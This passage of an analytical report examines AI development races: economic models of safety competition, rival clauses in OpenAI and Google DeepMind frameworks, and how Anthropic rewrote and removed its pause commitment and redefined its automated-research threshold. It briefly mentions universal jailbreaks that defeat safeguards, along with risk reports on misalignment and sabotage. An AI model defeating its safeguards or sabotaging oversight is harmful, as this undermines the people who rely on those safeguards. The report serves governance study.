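|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about capabilities removes the risk, while going from two teams to five raises it in every row. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team rarely beats four others.

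In this model, teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut its precautions, and so does a leader that learns the runner-up is close behind. This result is a problem for the argument that developers should be more open about their models. But the teams in this model choose their precautions only once and make no promises, so they cannot use information to catch a rival breaking one.

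The model also leaves out change over time, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams would reach the final safety level through a "ratchet effect", each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this would work between companies. One company cuts its safety spending to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut too. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth more to the winner than the risks it took.

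### When safety helps a company compete

Many products do not fit Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that every precaution slows development and that no customer will pay for it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. A company in such a market loses sales by neglecting safety. However, the paper's model also allows for a "safety tax", meaning that a given level of safety becomes more expensive as performance rises. Customers may want safety just as much from a stronger AI system, but the developer has to spend more to provide it.

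Competition can even push safety spending above the level that maximizes the industry's profits. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer such errors lowers its own costs and takes business from its competitors. Because it ignores what those competitors lose, it generally spends more on safety than would maximize the agencies' joint profit.

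The incentive is weaker for the AI provider. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it has to bargain with each over fees and captures only part of the value, so it may spend too little on safety. A frontier developer is more like the provider than the travel agency in this respect. Tsoy's model also covers only less severe errors, not catastrophes. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. Competition is therefore much more likely to support a promise about reliability than a promise to withhold a profitable model because of a remote but catastrophic danger.

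### When companies share the danger

Developers would themselves suffer in some catastrophes, which gives them a selfish reason for restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies this to two countries. A country receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. Racing reduces its safety from 1 to 0.85. If the countries are evenly matched and both hold back, each can expect 1 − *W*/2. Racing alone is worth at most 0.85, even if it guarantees victory, so it can be better than mutual restraint only if *W* is above 0.3. A government will race if it thinks the winner will take nearly everything, but not if it expects the loser to do almost as well.

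*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only mutual racing is stable if the danger is low, and only mutual restraint if it is high. In between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Government may be able to help most in this middle range, because a credible signal that both firms will slow down could be enough to get them to do so.

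Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This delay has the same effect as slow detection in the two-company example. Because developers respond to one another over time, Fudenberg and Koh's finding is the better guide to whether a promise will last. Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a reason to be careful about what becomes public. An inspector can confirm that a developer has kept its promise without telling the runner-up how far behind it is.

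*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers over the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. When the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1%. When only one developer adopts the slower pace, the other two slow down only partially, and the risk falls much less.

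These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then adjusted the strength of competition until the developers chose to race at that speed. The model therefore cannot show that competition is this strong. When Gan lowers the racing risk to 25%, competition for the commercial prize explains an average of 44% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. The gap between acting alone and acting together is more credible than any particular number, because a company that slows down bears the full commercial cost but controls only part of the danger.

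Experimental evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

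The researchers predicted that players would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to matter, as the title says, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Volunteers playing for small stakes are a poor substitute for a company's board, but their tendency to copy an opponent's risky move is relevant because some developers have written a similar response into their policies.

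### Rivals in the text of the frameworks

According to Fortune, when OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework appeared, critics singled out a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to a rival, but only under certain conditions. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and may adjust safeguards only in the same area of capability. It must also share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's. The stated purpose of this last condition is "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

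The framework also takes rivals into account in ordinary decisions about safeguards. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards on any model are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about the safeguards on them. OpenAI does not have to announce this or meet the clause's other conditions. If a competitor's weak safeguards tipped a close decision, outsiders would probably never learn of it.

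The 2025 provision still appears to be in force, although OpenAI was already revising the framework in August. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 announcement when it classified Astra on 1 September. At the end of that month, it was working on a further framework for safety during training.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is broader. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society much less if only one company applies them. It adds that Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This clause requires only that others generally fail to follow, whereas OpenAI's requires a particular release by a particular rival and limits the response with three conditions. Google's clause also sets no minimum for the company's own safeguards.

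A company with such a clause will not necessarily use it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that Google's September 2026 revision raised the required security for three kinds of dangerous capability. Google also began tracking models at levels below some of its existing thresholds. A company can tighten its rules while competition is intense, but a clause like Google's 2025 one makes it easier to loosen them again without breaking a promise.

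### How standards fall one step at a time

Marginal-risk reasoning is often sound for a single company but becomes a problem when every company uses it. If a dangerous model is already available to anyone, strict safeguards on a second, similar model may prevent little harm and send customers to the first.

A rule might let a company release a model if it adds no more than one percentage point to the existing yearly risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and each release adds the full point. The first release takes it to 2%, the second company measures from there and takes it to 3%, and after ten releases it stands at 11%, even though every company has complied. A fixed limit of 5% would have forbidden the fifth release. OpenAI's condition that a change must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk has the same weakness if the company judges each change separately.

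The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a lower limit, but the least careful developer determines that limit. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and three companies with OpenAI's clause scored 90, 85 and 80. A newcomer then releases a comparable model with a score of 50. If the three companies judge that the overall risk will hardly change, each may drop to 51. A later entrant at 30 would allow them to drop to 31.

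The three companies' safeguards may recover only partly. OpenAI has to stay ahead of the least careful developer, so if that rival improves from 50 to 70, the three companies must rise to at least 71, but nothing in the clause requires them to return to 90, 85 and 80. A company may also reduce its safeguards too far by mistake, because it sees its rival's safeguards only from outside and can underestimate them. Other companies can then truthfully cite that reduction as a reason for theirs. An expiry date on any reduction would help, because the old safeguards would return unless the company could show again that it had reason to relax them.

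A careful company still has reason to take its rivals into account, because if it refuses to adapt, it may lose the revenue that pays for its safety research and its influence on other companies. Anthropic's policy also has provisions on competitors. The companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on a common minimum standard, though antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

### The race to the top

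Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but believes that a responsible company can counteract it through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry. Many people also join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

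In the two-company example, this is a penalty for breaking the promise. A company will keep a safeguard without any law if abandoning it would mean losing recruits and customers worth more than 4. But recruits and customers can respond only to what they know about, so the pressure is weakest on the promises that are hardest to check. They can see whether a company publishes a framework or admits outside evaluators, but they cannot easily see whether it has quietly cut a testing period or reinterpreted a threshold.

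Eleven other companies had followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework by the end of 2025, which gives some support to Amodei's argument. But governments also deserve some of the credit, because the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised them a framework.

Companies evidently adopted the idea of a framework much more readily than one another's strongest commitments. SaferAI's graders scored the typical framework far below what they would have given a combination of the best existing provisions. The companies have also moved together in weakening their pledges to pause. If companies adopt a practice because a respected company did, they may also drop it if that company does.

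A more recent case fits Amodei's argument better. In autumn 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps for the industry. Six AI and chip companies signed the accord on 29 September, but a government had again brought them together. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast signatories develop AI.

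Amodei's strategy works better for the leading company, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) regards this as a serious objection. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence so that others will copy its safety practices, Anthropic also induces them to race. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers those practices far from adequate. Amodei also admits that a company can have some of the same influence from second place, so Anthropic could in principle give up its lead without giving up the strategy.

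Mowshowitz also doubts what recruits say about why they chose a company, though he thinks the effects are usually good. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices influenced their decision. Rival companies may then overestimate how much safety practices matter to recruits. That could improve safety for a while, but the effect might not last once rivals found that they could hire good people without such practices.

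The main disagreement is over how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much its lead speeds up the others, neither of which anyone has measured. In Gan's model, slowing down alone would reduce risk only modestly, which weakens the case for giving up the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on the leading firm's willingness to stop and wait while the other catches up. A lead gives a company room to wait, but it makes the race safer only if the company does so.

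Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not. The timing of rivals' decisions could help settle the disagreement. It would support Amodei if rivals slowed down or adopted stronger safeguards after Anthropic held back a model, but Mowshowitz's objection would be much harder to answer if they mainly brought forward their own releases each time Anthropic moved ahead.

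## How Anthropic's commitment to pause was written and removed

Anthropic's promise to pause was in force from 19 September 2023 to 24 February 2026. The company published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from that period, so readers can follow how it came to withdraw its most demanding commitment.

### The promise before 2026

The first version allowed only one exception to the pause, an "extreme emergency". Anthropic said it would invoke the exception only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly where it could.

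The second version, of 15 October 2024, kept the company's "commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. But Anthropic changed how it would determine whether it had to act. A model that reached the autonomous replication threshold would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. The company also dropped the sixfold safety margin because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. It replaced tests named in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

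At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully complied with the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that could not establish the sixfold margin. These lapses were small, and the company deserves credit for admitting them. It concluded, among other things, that its policies needed more flexibility, so it extended the testing interval from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

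The second version, in effect from October 2024, also had a broader escape clause. The 2023 version released Anthropic from its promise only if a catastrophe was looming. Under the new clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

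Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help a moderately resourced state develop biological and similar weapons. It also split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. But Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It considered the commitment needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. The old rule had required the company to decide what counted as too dangerous before it had a product at stake.

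On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed a footnote about ASL-3, the set of safeguards against model theft and against misuse by people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. The security standard had previously required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote removed the requirement to protect against any sophisticated insider. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for the first time.

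Anthropic said that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) than through an employee who steals the weights. The argument is sensible, but it would have been just as sensible six months earlier. The change corrected a mistake if Anthropic could have met the older wording on 22 May, but if it could not, the change lowered the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

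### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic explained that in the old policy it had promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable, regardless of what other developers did. In the new one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own.

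| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training or release without adequate safeguards | Ruled out, subject to the escape clause | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required above certain thresholds | Kept as a minimum, whatever competitors do |
| Higher safety levels | Required above later thresholds, but largely undefined | Replaced by recommendations for the industry |
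| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Required stronger safeguards | Leads to monitoring, security research and outside review |
| Published risk assessment | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Non-binding descriptions of plans | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals |

Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's security commitments, in a way that is easy to miss. RAND, a research organization, ranks the protection of model weights from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5, and Level 4 should stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says that developers will probably need security at about Level 4 once their models can help create novel biological weapons or automate AI research, but it does not commit to that level itself. For novel biological weapons,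 it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For automated research, it promises ambitious research projects on security but does not commit to reaching any particular level.

The Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress on them. The Risk Reports are more demanding. In each, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If a decision to continue depends heavily on the argument that rivals are already creating the same danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Other reports need approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past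 the automated-research threshold, and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions.

What remains of the pause is in Appendix A, on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
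- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but not necessarily a delay.

Neither promise of delay covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when a company in the two-company example loses most by keeping its promise. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Both also depend on evidence about other companies' secret models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough. Version 3.0 lets the company continue unless it has strong evidence about its competitors, whereas in 2023 it had to pause unless it could point to an emergency.

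### Why Anthropic said it made the change

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation the policy describes "has not yet arisen".

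A second reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 uses biology as its example of this "zone of ambiguity". The company's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and its results were ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

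The delay is a problem partly because of the company's own release schedule. If a trial takes six months and a developer releases a stronger model every three, the results will always be for a model two generations old. A developer that waited for the trial before releasing the next model would have results for its latest one. Anthropic can't make laboratory work much faster, but it does choose how often to release models, although it does so in a competitive market.

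The announcement also says that the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites RAND's finding that Security Level 5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. This finding is good evidence about Level 5 but much weaker evidence about Level 4, which Anthropic recommends for the industry but does not promise to reach.

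Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models approached dangerous thresholds. It says that policy instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety made little progress at the US federal level. Ambiguous test results made it harder to persuade others to act.

These reasons partly depend on one another. The first version already called for a pause if nobody could build a safeguard in time. Ambiguous test results did not require Anthropic to drop the pause either. When it was unsure about biological risk in 2025, it assumed the worst and applied the safeguards. Both problems lead to abandoning the pause only if the downsides of pausing are too great, and in Anthropic's account they are too great mainly because competitors would continue.

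### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defended the change at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One argument for it is that if meeting a trigger has severe consequences for a company, the company has a reason not to admit that the trigger has been met.

Suppose a pause would cost a company 100. If its model has crossed a threshold, continuing would cause damage that the company values at 150, and pausing would prevent all of it. The company should then expect to gain from declaring the threshold crossed only if it thinks the probability of a crossing is above two-thirds. Evidence as ambiguous as the biology trials may never raise its estimate that high, and its staff can sincerely report that they have not established a crossing.

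If a declaration requires only closer monitoring and a public report, which cost 15 and prevent 60 of the 150 in damage, the company does better to declare at any probability above 25%. At a probability of 50%, it declares under the lighter rule, and the expected damage is 45. It would not declare under the strict rule, and the expected damage would be 75. But at 90%, the company pauses under the strict rule and prevents all the damage, whereas the lighter rule leaves an expected 81.

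On these numbers, the lighter rule is better while the evidence is ambiguous but much worse once the evidence is strong. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if the evidence stays ambiguous. It also assumes that the developer has to decide whether to pause. An outside body that lost nothing from a pause would have less reason to wait for near-certainty.

There is some evidence that the problem was real, but it is not conclusive. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company trying to avoid a burdensome trigger might well reach the same decision. But crossing that threshold would have required a written case on the risks of misaligned models, not a pause,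 and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Its activation of ASL-3 in 2025 also suggests that it did not exploit every doubt. However, the company has since described the cost of those safeguards as reasonable, so activating them was a fairly mild test of its willingness to act.

### The automated-research threshold after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It rewrote the threshold for automated AI research twice:

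| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold met |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress reaches double the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly in large part because of automation |
| 3.4, July | As in April, but progress must also be double the fastest extended rate seen without such help, and further acceleration must seem likely, not merely possible |

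In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain. Anthropic added that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, which the February wording could also have meant.

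The difference between the two readings is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Because progress also depends on computing power, algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. That improvement depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Researchers who were twice as productive would have met the easier reading of the February wording but fallen far short of the April wording. Anthropic said that it had always meant the harder reading and did not regard the change as significant.

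The July revision deals with a different case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools but stays at the old rate with them. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, which could meet the April condition. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is supposed to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. The refinement is reasonable, but it also made the trigger harder to meet at a time when the company was getting close to it.

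Other changes tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological weapons from a model that "significantly" helps an attacker to one that can stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The new threshold is more precise but probably harder to reach. Version 3.4 guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It also required the company to disclose when it had redacted the public version. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

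The zone of ambiguity soon reappeared in AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. In November, Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the private material, concluded from METR's public findings that it had been.

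*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share offering, where the company announced its decision on the threshold. In an early November amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The last two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress that it expects but has not yet observed.

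Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when doing so no longer required it to pause, as the argument about incentives would predict. But its models had also improved a great deal since February. A company selling shares can also face legal claims if it conceals a serious risk from investors, so the prospectus may have encouraged candour at least as much as the lighter policy did.

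Version 2.2 would have required stronger safeguards if AI progress accelerated dramatically, and a pause if those safeguards were not ready. Under version 3.4, the determination leads to monitoring, security research and outside review, and whether Anthropic must delay depends on what it knows about its competitors. Anthropic can still choose to go further. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models later that month.

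The new reviews improve on the old policy, but Anthropic still controls much of what readers learn from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of their review, though it made no redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers go faster. If that is right, competition makes developers less open as well as less restrained.

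### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic did not break the commitment in the narrow sense of acting against it while it was in force. The company followed the policy's existing procedure for amendments and published the new text. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. But he concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

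The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He ordered the crew to ignore any request to untie him. Nobody outside Anthropic had the crew's role of refusing such a request. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto.

Critics of the change say that Anthropic had encouraged people to treat the promise as binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft the first version of Anthropic's policy, defended such policies in a post titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. As late as May 2025, Anthropic introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers had to study the amendment procedure and the footnotes to learn how easily the company could withdraw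 the promise.

People also made decisions based on what Anthropic said. Some recruits drawn by its responsible practices may have chosen Anthropic over a competitor, or defended it to sceptical colleagues, because they believed it would pause when its own rules required. If they were misled, Anthropic's compliance with its amendment procedure does little to excuse that.

The critics' broader objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would seriously disadvantage the developer, which is also when the developer most wants to rewrite the promise. Anthropic removed its general promise because it expected to face the situation its escape clause described, although by its own account no developer had yet paused while others moved ahead. Amending the policy did not require Anthropic to identify a rival that lacked equivalent safeguards, as using the escape clause would have.

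Still, the old policy had some effect while it lasted. According to Anthropic, the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop better systems for blocking dangerous biological content, and other companies adopted similar defences. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but the ASL-3 safeguards do exist. Some of the new, non-binding goals have produced results too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for testing its biological safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The system is meant to find weaknesses at least as well as the company's outside testers. A public goal can evidently motivate useful work without a threat to stop training. But Anthropic wanted this system anyway, so finishing it is weak evidence that a goal would make the company accept a long delay.

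*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reaches a mixed verdict. It credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, but the new policy has no general equivalent of the original pause. According to Anthropic, the new regulations require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. This makes some of the policy's transparency compulsory but does not replace the commitment to pause.

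### How much competition explains

The timing of version 3.0 fits both a commercial explanation and a more innocent one. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels, and less than nine months later it declared the automated-research threshold met. It therefore removed a burdensome obligation shortly before it would probably have applied. But a company that had honestly concluded that the old rule was unworkable would also have wanted to change it before it applied.

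Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and since February 2026 it has strengthened its reporting and given the Trust more power. A company that only wanted fewer constraints would probably not have done this. But the rules on when Anthropic must stop have mostly become looser. It replaced an automatic trigger with more testing, widened its escape clause, and then withdrew the general promise to pause. Better reporting makes up for some of this because outsiders can see more of the risk the company is taking, but it does not oblige the company to take less risk.

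Comparing companies is less helpful because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all faced similar competition and the same change in American politics, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. It does show that Anthropic did not simply copy the clauses on rivals that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025, since Anthropic's own escape clause dates from 2024.

Anthropic's stated reasons are the best evidence in this case because the company named competition as a cause, which companies rarely do. It wrote that the change was "driven by a collective action problem", and Kaplan said much the same. The ambiguity of the tests explains why Anthropic stopped relying on fixed lists of tests and safeguards, but not why it no longer promises to wait when it cannot show that a model is safe. Competition probably accounts for most of that change, and political disappointment added to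 the pressure. If Anthropic had expected governments to hold its rivals to the same rule, it would have had much less reason to abandon it.

Competition is a broader cause than commercial pressure. Anthropic says it feared losing its influence over safety, and Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says the company would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. A company that cared only about revenue could give the same reasons, since a developer that falls behind loses customers as well as influence. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time over the military use of its models, so it was not giving way to every customer.

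Anthropic's board papers from the months before February 2026 could show how much revenue mattered. They would point to commercial pressure if they included an estimate of what a pause would cost in sales or investment, or showed that the company had rejected a version that kept the pause but let outsiders decide whether to pause. Anthropic's own account would be much more convincing if the papers dealt mainly with inconclusive biology trials and the safety records of particular rivals.

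## How infrastructure spending and scale change the cost of a delay

A developer that holds back a model still has to pay for the computers it reserved to run it. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its annualized revenue was less than a tenth of that. The contracts would make a long fall in revenue dangerous, but a delay of a few weeks costs far less than one would expect from the total, unless customers leave or the company is about to sell shares.

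### How a long-term computing contract works

Data centres take years to build, so a developer must reserve computing power long before it knows how many customers it will have. The supplier is usually a cloud partner, a company that sells computing power to the developer and often invests in the developer and sells its models. The partner pays for buildings and chips in advance, and the developer promises minimum payments for years.

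*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the partners deliver it. Delaying a model therefore doesn't postpone the payments, although a late data centre does.

Some contracts are much easier to leave. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for a total of up to $45 billion. According to the investment firm InterCapital, either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

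Dario Amodei described the difficulty of deciding how much capacity to reserve at a conference in December 2025. If Anthropic reserves too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, revenue may not cover the payments. He said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. A company that plans this cautiously has some room for a delay as well as for weak demand.

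Anthropic has committed to spend much more than its customers have committed to pay it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion in payments due in the year from 30 September. It told investors that it "must grow" its customer base and revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

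A developer can borrow or sell shares until its revenue catches up with its spending. Lenders want repayment on fixed dates, while shareholders have no right to repayment but expect the company to become more valuable. According to the research firm PitchBook (2026), a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. That is five to seven times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

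### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and owe

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | $13 billion in 2025 |
| Operating result | Adjusted margin of 11% in the third quarter of 2026 | Loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 |
| Commitments | $900.9 billion up to 2045 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years, as of November 2025 |
| Share offering | Raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 | Filed confidentially in June 2026, then delayed |

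The figures for Anthropic's revenue and commitments come from its amended prospectus, as reported by EconoTimes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the margin and dismisses a reported $80 billion loss as an effect of the rising share price on the value of the company's notes. The amount raised comes from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

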